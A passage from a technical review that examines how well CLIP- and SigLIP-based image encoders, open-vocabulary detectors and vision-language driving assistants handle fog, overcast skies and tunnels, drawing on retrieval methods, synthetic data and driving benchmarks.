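Some newer studies favour synthetic images. *SynGallery* (2026) placed pictures of real paintings in virtual galleries and rendered them from several viewpoints. With 12,403 training images, the recognition score was 73.5 for the renders and 67.2 for the original studio photographs. The renders show how a painting looks to a visitor standing to one side, which the originals do not. *VisionFoundry* (2026) found that generated images beat natural ones by 0.3 to 2.6 points on several visual question answering tests when both came with the same kind of questions and answers.

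The *SynGallery* result is probably the better guide for weather. Adding fog to a real street photograph supplies the missing condition and keeps the real cars, much as the renders add missing viewpoints of real paintings. An entirely generated street scene also has to depict the cars accurately.

None of Geng and colleagues' five tasks involves a change in weather or light, and they explicitly left robustness to later work. Their main example, aircraft recognition, also suits retrieval unusually well because photographers often name the exact aircraft model in the caption.

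### Adapting CLIP with retrieved images

Several methods use retrieved images to adapt CLIP to a task. They differ mainly in how much of the model they change.

Neural Priming changes only the classifier. Wallingford, Ramanujan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Priming for Sample-Efficient Adaptation*, search LAION-2B for captions that contain the category names and discard pictures that CLIP assigns to another category. They average the embeddings of the remaining pictures in each category to get an image-based classifier $W_{\text{img}}$, then blend it with the usual text-based one:

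$$W=(1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{img}}+\alpha\,W_{\text{text}},\qquad \alpha=e^{-n/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of retrieved pictures and $\sigma$ controls how quickly they gain influence. With few pictures, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the text dominates. The method raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 70.8%.

A second version of the method also uses the unlabelled test images, keeping only the 10 retrieved pictures most similar to each one. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points on sketches, renditions and other shifted collections. A developer with unlabelled foggy frames could use them the same way to pick out the foggier web pictures, but Wallingford and colleagues didn't test weather.

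*Learning Customized Visual Models with Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge* (Liu, Son and colleagues, 2023) introduces REACT, a method that retrieves pictures whose caption or image is similar to a query. Matching captions gives pictures that fit the category better, while matching images gives more varied captions. REACT then adds new layers to the image encoder and trains only those. Training on a retrieved set about 3% as large as CLIP's original training data raised zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by up to 5.4 points.

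SWAT, the method in *Few-Shot Recognition via Stage-Wise Retrieval-Augmented Finetuning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), fine-tunes the whole image encoder. It combines about 500 retrieved pictures per category with 16 or fewer labelled pictures from the task itself. The table shows average accuracy over nine tasks with 16 labelled pictures per category. "Rare" categories are the 10% with the fewest retrieved pictures.

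| Fine-tuning data | All categories | Rare categories |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pictures only | 62.8% | 44.2% |
| Labelled task pictures only | 76.3% | 73.6% |
| Both, with patches swapped between pictures | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| The same, then the classifier retrained on task pictures | 78.2% | 74.1% |

Sixteen pictures from the task helped far more than 500 from the web, partly because some categories had few retrieved pictures and partly because web pictures look different from the task's own. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with 90% accuracy, although both were real photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that networks can also easily tell generated images from real ones. For a driving company, a few labelled frames of fog from its own cameras may therefore be more useful than a large collection of retrieved or generated images.

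*Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (Wang, Liu and Kong, 2025) provides the closest test of robustness. When retrieved images were added to fine-tuning on ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed (72.6% to 72.9%), but average accuracy on four shifted datasets rose from 60.9% to 63.3%.

| Test collection | Labelled pictures only | SWAT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 48.1% | 54.9% | 6.8 |
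| Renditions | 75.3% | 81.2% | 5.9 |
| Pictures that fooled an older network | 49.0% | 50.9% | 1.8 |
| New photographs collected like ImageNet | 64.9% | 66.5% | 1.7 |

The gains are large for drawings and small for photographs. A web search for "bus" returns drawings of buses as well as photographs, so retrieval supplies what the first two tests require. Retrieval would help with fog in the same way only if the search returned enough foggy pictures, which a search for the object's name alone probably wouldn't do.

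Retrieved pictures can also help a developer decide when to stop fine-tuning. The obvious method is to stop when accuracy on the retrieved pictures peaks, but it starts falling almost at once, so this method would select the original model. Wang and colleagues instead save the model at regular intervals and choose the version with the highest value of

$$\frac{2\,\Delta_{\text{task}}\,\Delta_{\text{retrieved}}}{\Delta_{\text{task}}+\Delta_{\text{retrieved}}},$$

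where each $\Delta$ is a version's accuracy on one set of pictures minus the lowest accuracy of any saved version on that set. The score is high only if both are high. This raised average accuracy on the shifted collections from 59.3% to 60.9% without training on any retrieved pictures. About 50 pictures per category were enough, and 25 worked nearly as well. A developer could try this with a small set of labelled foggy pictures, which would be much easier to collect than a training set.

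### Can a search find the right object in the right conditions?

Vendrow and colleagues collected pictures of ImageNet objects under five changes, including "at night" and "in the snow", from the Bing image search engine, a CLIP-based search of the LAION-5B collection, and their own generator. Five crowd workers looked at each grid of 48 pictures and marked either those that showed the object or those that showed the intended change.

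Images retrieved from LAION showed the wanted change about as often as generated images did, but they more often lacked the object. Bing's images were worse than the generated ones in both respects. A search for a golden retriever at night, for example, might return a night scene without the dog. If 80% of the results show night and 60% show the dog, and the two are independent, only 48% show both.

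The comparison somewhat favoured the generator, which had learned what each object looks like from ImageNet's own pictures. Vendrow and colleagues also used CLIP to discard the generator's failures. They don't describe a similar filter for the search results, whereas Geng and colleagues discarded 70% of their search results. The comparison also measured only what the pictures show, not whether training on them helps a model.

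### Searching for cars in a foggy tunnel

If a developer used Geng and colleagues' retrieval pipeline to find pictures of cars in a foggy tunnel, a search for "car" would also find "scarf" and "postcard", because caption matching looks for strings of letters. Matching whole words would prevent this, but words can still be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues' search for lemons, for example, returned a lemon-yellow umbrella. Captions also leave things out, so a search could miss the perfect picture if its caption gives only the name of a mountain pass.

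An embedding search doesn't depend on exact words, but it might return a misty railway tunnel or a foggy lane under arching trees. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) warns that embeddings of whole images often record which objects are present but not how they are arranged. They may fail to distinguish a pedestrian on the pavement from one in the road. Similarly, a car inside a tunnel and a car parked above one could get nearly the same score.

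The 30% filter could then remove the most useful pictures. It keeps the pictures that CLIP scores as most similar to a description such as "a photo of a car", and a car barely visible through fog will tend to score low. The developer would be left mostly with cars that CLIP already recognises. Using the whole phrase as the description would favour foggy pictures, but it would also keep pictures of foggy tunnels with no car in them.

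Few of the remaining pictures would show the road as a driver sees it. If the search returned 2,000 pictures, the filter would keep 600, and if one in ten of those had the right viewpoint, 60 would be left. These would have a label for the whole picture but no boxes around the cars. Someone would have to draw the boxes, and in dense fog they might not be able to tell where the cars are.

The developer could instead search for foggy roads and tunnels separately, since both are more common than the combination. The model would then have to combine the two conditions, and the earlier experiments with sketches suggest it would only partly succeed. A generator can produce the whole scene on request, so generated images are most useful in cases like this, provided they show the cars accurately.

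### Searching a company's own driving logs

A company that tests cars can also search its own recordings. These have the right viewpoint and camera, and an outside image generator has probably never trained on them, so they can add information that the generator lacks. According to *SMc2f* (2026), a single vehicle can produce terabytes of data per hour, far too much to search by hand.

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) measured how well image-text models can search driving recordings. The team combined 423,798 frames from 11 driving datasets, including BDD100K and ACDC, and had people label 90 rare kinds of object and scene. The categories include fog, snow and tunnels, but not overcast skies. The labelling took eight months, at more than a minute per image.

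The score is mean average precision. For one category with $K$ relevant frames, average precision is

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}P(k)\,r(k),$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of relevant frames among the first $k$ results, and $r(k)$ is 1 if result $k$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't. If the three relevant frames come first, fourth and tenth, the score is $(1+0.5+0.3)/3=0.6$, or 60%. The table shows averages in per cent. The "scene" group contains fog, snow and tunnels, along with flashing lights and open doors, bonnets and boots.

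| Model | All 90 categories, text query | Scenes, text query | Scenes, example images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 7.5 | 23.2 | 12.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 8.6 | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| NACLIP | 9.6 | 26.0 | 2.5 |
| NARADIO | 14.3 | 15.4 | 10.4 |

NARADIO compares the query with thousands of small patches in each frame, which helps it find small objects. It does worse than OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2 on scenes, perhaps because fog is easier to recognise in the whole picture than in a patch. Embacher and colleagues found that NARADIO sometimes mistook a dirty windscreen for fog. That mistake may do little harm in a detector's training data if the boxes around the cars are right, but it would make a test set for fog unreliable.

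The scene scores are averages over eight different categories, so they don't show how well the models find fog. Tunnels are generally easier to find than rarer things, while open doors and boots are hard and lower the average. In all four models, a written query worked better than five example images, so a developer with a few foggy frames should probably describe the fog in words too.

Smaller studies suggest that weather searches can work well, though they set easier tests. *SceneMiner* (2026) reports that the top three results were all correct for six night and rain queries in nuScenes. But the system also required matching words in the dataset's official scene descriptions, so the results depended partly on human-written text. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) found that existing vision-language models did poorly at locating described interactions between road users in 1,000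 driving logs, but these are harder to recognise than weather.

Another approach is to have a model describe each recording and then search the descriptions. Sun, Jin and Staron (2025), in *An Empirical study on LLM-based Log Retrieval for Software Engineering Metadata Management*, tried this on 1,473 clips of 20 seconds each from the driving-software company Zenseact. The descriptions depended heavily on the prompt. For one clip of a bridge, the same model described a sunny day with one prompt and cloudy weather with another. A search for overcast skies could therefore miss the clip, depending on the prompt, although newer models may be more consistent.

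Sun and colleagues also turned signals from the car, such as speed, braking and position, into text that the search could use. These signals could make tunnels easy to find, because a company could compare the car's route with a map or look for places where satellite positioning briefly fails.

Even a perfect search can't find weather that the cars never recorded. If fog were as rare as in BDD100K's validation set (13 of 10,000 images), a million frames would contain about 1,300 foggy ones. At ten frames per second, that is just over two minutes of video, which might all come from one drive.

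The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train three detectors on the same clear-day images. The first would also get foggy frames from driving logs, the second the same number of generated fog images, and the third more clear frames. They could then test all three on ACDC's real fog images. Embacher and colleagues' annotators have already marked the foggy frames in ten other driving datasets, so most of the search for real fog is done.

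## Do detectors and driving assistants built on these models inherit the weakness?

Detectors that accept any class name do worse on degraded images, and the errors seem to start in the image encoder. Driving assistants, which answer questions about the road, often appear to be less affected. But several score about as well with no image, so a stable score in fog may only mean that the assistant is answering without using the image.

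### Two ways to reuse an encoder

An open-vocabulary detector takes its class names as text. Its image encoder turns the picture into a map of features, and later layers propose boxes and compute an embedding $r$ for each one. The detector then scores each box for class $c$ by the similarity $r\cdot g_c$, where $g_c$ is the embedding of the class name, much as CLIP does for a whole picture. RegionCLIP starts from CLIP's image encoder, while GLIP also matches regions to text but trains a different image encoder.

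In a driving assistant, the encoder produces an embedding for each patch of the picture. A small network called a projector converts these into the format of word embeddings, and a language model processes them together with the question.

Only some driving assistants contain CLIP or SigLIP. LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and the Phi-3 models that accept images use CLIP encoders, while PaliGemma and SmolVLM use SigLIP. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) lists SigLIP 2 as the encoder in small versions of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL use their own encoders, and OpenAI and Google don't disclose what GPT and Gemini use. Results for these four are evidence about driving assistants in general, not about CLIP or SigLIP.

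### Detectors that accept any class name

*Robust Onion* compares more than 40 versions of six open-vocabulary detectors, mostly on everyday photographs degraded by pixelation, simulated air turbulence or motion blur. It measures how much of a detector's accuracy on clean images remains when the images are degraded.

The backbone mattered most. GLEE, one of the six, comes with three different backbones. Under pixelation, it kept 50% of its accuracy with a ResNet, 70% with a large Swin transformer and 84% with EVA-02, which learned partly by imitating a CLIP-type encoder. Under turbulence, it kept 27% with the ResNet, 53% with Swin and 51% with EVA-02. RegionCLIP, the detector most closely linked to CLIP, kept only 35% to 46% under pixelation before further training. Its backbone is one of CLIP's old ResNets, which also did badly when researchers tested the encoders alone.

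To find where in the model the damage occurs, the researchers plotted the features of clean and degraded pictures at several depths. The two sets of features were far apart in the early layers of the backbone and overlapped more in the later ones. The next stage, which refines the features, made little difference, but the stage that combines features of different scales with the text brought the two sets closer together. Mentioning low resolution in the text had almost no effect, much like naming the weather in a CLIP prompt.

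The plots are suggestive but not conclusive. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so blur should change their output even in a network that copes well with it. The comparison of backbones is stronger evidence because it measures accuracy.

The results on driving images come from GLIP-T, which has a small Swin backbone. The table gives scores for GLIP-T as published, after fine-tuning on BDD100K's training images, and after the remedy that *Robust Onion* proposes. The BDD100K scores use a looser standard for a correct box, so they are not comparable with the others.

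| Test images | No fine-tuning | Everything fine-tuned | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, partly cloudy | 43.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |
| BDD100K, overcast | 47.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 |
| BDD100K, fog | 46.6 | 69.5 | 65.5 |
| BDD100K, all images | 31.4 | 66.4 | 55.2 |
| DAWN, fog | 32.6 | 31.6 | 34.0 |
| DAWN, all images | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.1 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, densest fog | 21.4 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| Virtual KITTI 2, fog | 15.6 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
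| Virtual KITTI 2, overcast | 11.2 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Everyday photographs | 46.6 | 3.0 | 33.4 |

On BDD100K, GLIP-T did better under overcast skies than under partly cloudy ones. This reassuring result is one of the few for real overcast images, although the two groups may also differ in roads, traffic and time of day. The overall score is lower than the score for any weather in the table, probably because it includes the clear images, most of which are not from daytime. The fog score is nearly worthless if it is based on the 13 foggy images in the validation set.

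Overcast images also formed a more distinct cluster in the backbone's features than rainy or snowy ones, yet the detector scored higher on them. So a visible shift in the features is again a poor guide to accuracy.

Scores on Virtual KITTI 2, by contrast, suggest a large loss under overcast skies. If the overall score of 20.9 is roughly the average over the ten versions of its simulated drives, the seven without fog, rain or cloud average about 24, more than twice the overcast score. But it is hard to believe that cloud is worse for a detector than fog, so an oddity in the rendering or the scoring seems at least as likely as a real loss.

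The remedy adds a grid of trainable values to the feature maps in the frozen backbone and passes information between features from different layers. The two parts together have 2.4 million trainable weights, about 1% as many as the whole detector. The detector gained 23.8 points on BDD100K, but it trained on that dataset's labels and improved by similar amounts in every kind of weather, so the gain mostly doesn't reflect greater robustness. Scores on other datasets are a better test of robustness, and there the remedy added 1.4 points in DAWN's real fog and 6.8 in simulated fog.

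The remedy's clearer advantage is that it does less damage than fine-tuning the whole detector, which lowered the score on DAWN's fog, rain and sandstorm images and almost destroyed the detector's ability to detect everyday objects. With the remedy, the detector kept about 70% of that ability.

### Assistants that answer without looking

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 12 assistants on DriveBench, a benchmark with 19,200 images and 20,498 questions about what is on the road, what will happen next and what the car should do. The images come from nuScenes, and the benchmark's 15 corruptions include simulated fog, rain, snow, darkness and brightness.

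Most assistants scored almost the same on corrupted images as on clean ones. GPT-4o's perception score, graded from 0 to 100 by another language model, went from 35.4 to 35.3. People's scores fell from 47.7 to 38.3, so the corruptions did make the task harder.

Xie and colleagues then replaced the pictures with black ones. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how another road user is moving.

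| Assistant | Image encoder | Clean image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | CLIP | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | CLIP | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | CLIP | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | Its own | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | Its own | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People scored 93.3% on the clean images. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed, which was apparently right half the time. Other assistants could use clues in the question, which includes the camera's name and the object's position in the picture. For example, a car in the middle of the front view is probably driving straight on.

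A simple formula shows why this makes an assistant look robust. Let $v$ be the share of questions it answers from the picture, $s$ its accuracy on those, and $g$ its accuracy when it guesses. Its overall accuracy is

$$a=v\,s+(1-v)\,g .$$

Suppose fog lowers $s$, the accuracy on questions for which an assistant uses the picture, from 90% to 60%. An assistant that uses the picture for 80% of the questions loses 24 percentage points of overall accuracy, while one that uses it for 20% loses only 6. The second seems four times as robust because it answers most questions without using the picture.

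Low scores without a picture also need careful interpretation. Qwen2-VL's larger version and Phi-3 scored below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers, perhaps because they often declined to answer. Declining is the right response to a black image, but it is scored as a mistake.

When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy in fog fell by 9 points and LLaVA-NeXT's by 14, and some answers now stated that the picture was too poor to judge. The assistants often recognised the weather when asked about it directly. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 correctly identified 70% of the weather and lighting corruptions, so its CLIP encoder must pass on information about the weather, even though the assistant rarely uses it when answering other questions.

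### Should the answer change when fog appears?

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six assistants yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They used 108 real images from BDD100K and also edited the 24 clear ones to add fog, rain or snow. The last column shows how often an answer changed when fog appeared.

| Assistant | Clear | Fog | Night | Answers changed by added fog |
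|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 67.6% | 67.1% | 75.5% | 39.6% |
| SmolVLM | 69.4% | 70.5% | 79.6% | 32.2% |
| Moondream | 36.6% | 66.1% | 80.2% | 16.7% |
| LLaVA-OV | 78.7% | 76.6% | 93.1% | 37.3% |
| InternVL3 | 82.5% | 66.2% | 85.6% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.3% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 38.1% |

All six were more accurate at night than on clear days, whereas detectors are less accurate at night. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the cautious answer is usually right at night, so an assistant can score well by recommending caution. The effect is clearest in Moondream, which tends to answer yes and did badly on clear days, when drivers need few precautions.

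Gangisetty and colleagues treat a high rate of changed answers as a sign that an assistant is using the picture, whereas the CLIP hazard test counted a changed answer as a failure. Either reading can be right, depending on the question. Fog should change the answer to a question about headlights, but not to one about whether there is a traffic light. The rates of changed answers would be much more useful if they separated the two kinds of question. The results for real fog are also uncertain because they come from only 16 images.

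The assistants also made language errors that better vision would not fix. Four of the six scored below 50% on negated questions, such as whether headlights are not needed, and only Qwen2.5-VL did clearly better than chance, at 73.4%.

### Real bad weather

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests driving assistants on real recordings made in rain, sleet, snow and fog. It contains more than 13,000 questions about roughly 1,300 moments, and the assistants receive camera images together with pictures made from laser and radar measurements.

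Some questions asked whether a given sensor could observe an object fully, partly or not at all. Only four of the 11 existing assistants did best in normal weather, although Yan and colleagues report that most did. Two of those four have identical weather scores, probably because of a copying error. Fog lowered the score for nine of the 11, usually by 2 to 11 points. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, fell from 41.6% to 34.8%.

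The guessing problem also appears in the questions about decisions. Qwen3-VL's 32B version chose the right cautious action 99.8% of the time but identified the source of the risk only 60.1% of the time. If slowing down is nearly always the right answer, an assistant can choose it without noticing the hazard. The labels may also favour some systems, since Qwen3-VL and Gemini helped write and refine the questions and then did well on them. However, people checked the questions, and InternVL3 did poorly even though it also helped write them.

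Yan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL, first on normal-weather questions and then on bad-weather ones. Its average on the decision questions rose from 67.5% to 86.4%. On DriveBench's fog images, which it hadn't trained on, accuracy on perception questions rose only from 41.5% to 43.0%. Much of the first gain may therefore come from learning the style of the questions.

### Tasks that are harder to guess

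An assistant can't easily guess which pixels belong to an object. *WeatherReasonSeg* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests models by giving them an indirect description of an object, such as its purpose, and asking them to outline it. The benchmark has 8,811 image-description pairs with simulated bad weather and 35,910 with real images from ACDC. The scores below are like mIoU, but averaged over images instead of classes.

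| Model | Clean | Light simulated fog | Heavy simulated fog | Real fog | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 48.7 | 41.8 | 39.4 | 18.9 | 14.7 |
| Seg-Zero | 57.5 | 53.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 | 28.9 |

LISA is built on LLaVA, so it contains a CLIP encoder. Simulated fog lowered its score by 9.3 points, and most of that drop appeared in light fog. Scores on real images were lower, but those images are of different scenes and Du and colleagues give no clear-weather score for them, so the results don't show that real fog is worse than simulated fog. They describe fog and night as the worst real conditions, but every model they tested did best in fog by this measure.

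They also argue that the main problem is reasoning rather than perception, because SAM2, a model that outlines objects, still scored 82.2 in real fog. But SAM2 received the true location of each object. Finding a faint object is probably the hardest part of the task in fog, so this result can't show whether reasoning or perception is the main problem.

A path is also harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer, though knowing the car's recent movement helps. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained several planners based on LLaVA-Interleave, which has a SigLIP encoder. With cameras alone, their own planner's average error rose from 0.43 metres on clean images to 0.62 in simulated fog and 0.65 in darkness. When they added laser and radar data, fog raised the error only from 0.39 to 0.41 metres.

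Another planner, OpenEMMA, had an error of 0.95 metres on clean images and between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under all six corruptions, from rain to excessive brightness. It also receives five seconds of the car's speed and steering history. The nearly constant error across corruptions suggests that it relied mainly on that history when the images were degraded.

### Does the failure start in the encoder?

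When an assistant misses a pedestrian, the encoder may have failed to represent the person, or the language model may have failed to use what the encoder supplied. Theodoridis and colleagues call the first a perceptual failure and the second a cognitive failure. To distinguish them, they used a driving simulator to make sets of pictures that differ in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which way a bicycle faces. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the features at each layer of six small assistants. If a probe separates the pictures correctly but the assistant answers wrongly, the failure is cognitive.

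Up to 20 metres, the probes detected a pedestrian or a traffic barrel almost perfectly from the middle of the encoder onwards. At 30 to 50 metres they did worse, and the difference first appeared in the encoder. Their performance partly recovered in the language model, probably because it received the question and the encoder did not.

For direction, by contrast, the SigLIP 2 encoders in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL kept enough information about close objects to tell which way a bicycle or pedestrian faced. The language models mostly failed to carry that information into their answers, so a better encoder would not have solved the problem. An assistant fine-tuned for driving showed much the same pattern.

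A probe can miss information that the features hold in a more complicated form. Theodoridis and colleagues also averaged the features over large areas, which may have diluted information about small objects. They avoided weather that made the object hard to see, so the study didn't test fog. Still, fog removes the most contrast from distant objects, which the encoders already represented poorly in good visibility. Fog would therefore probably cause perceptual failures at long range first, while many mistakes about nearby objects would remain cognitive.

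Researchers could test this directly in the same simulator by keeping a pedestrian at 20 metres, thickening the fog in steps, and recording both the probe's accuracy and the assistant's, with a black picture as a control. They could repeat the test under an overcast sky and in a tunnel, since none of the assistant benchmarks here scores either condition separately.
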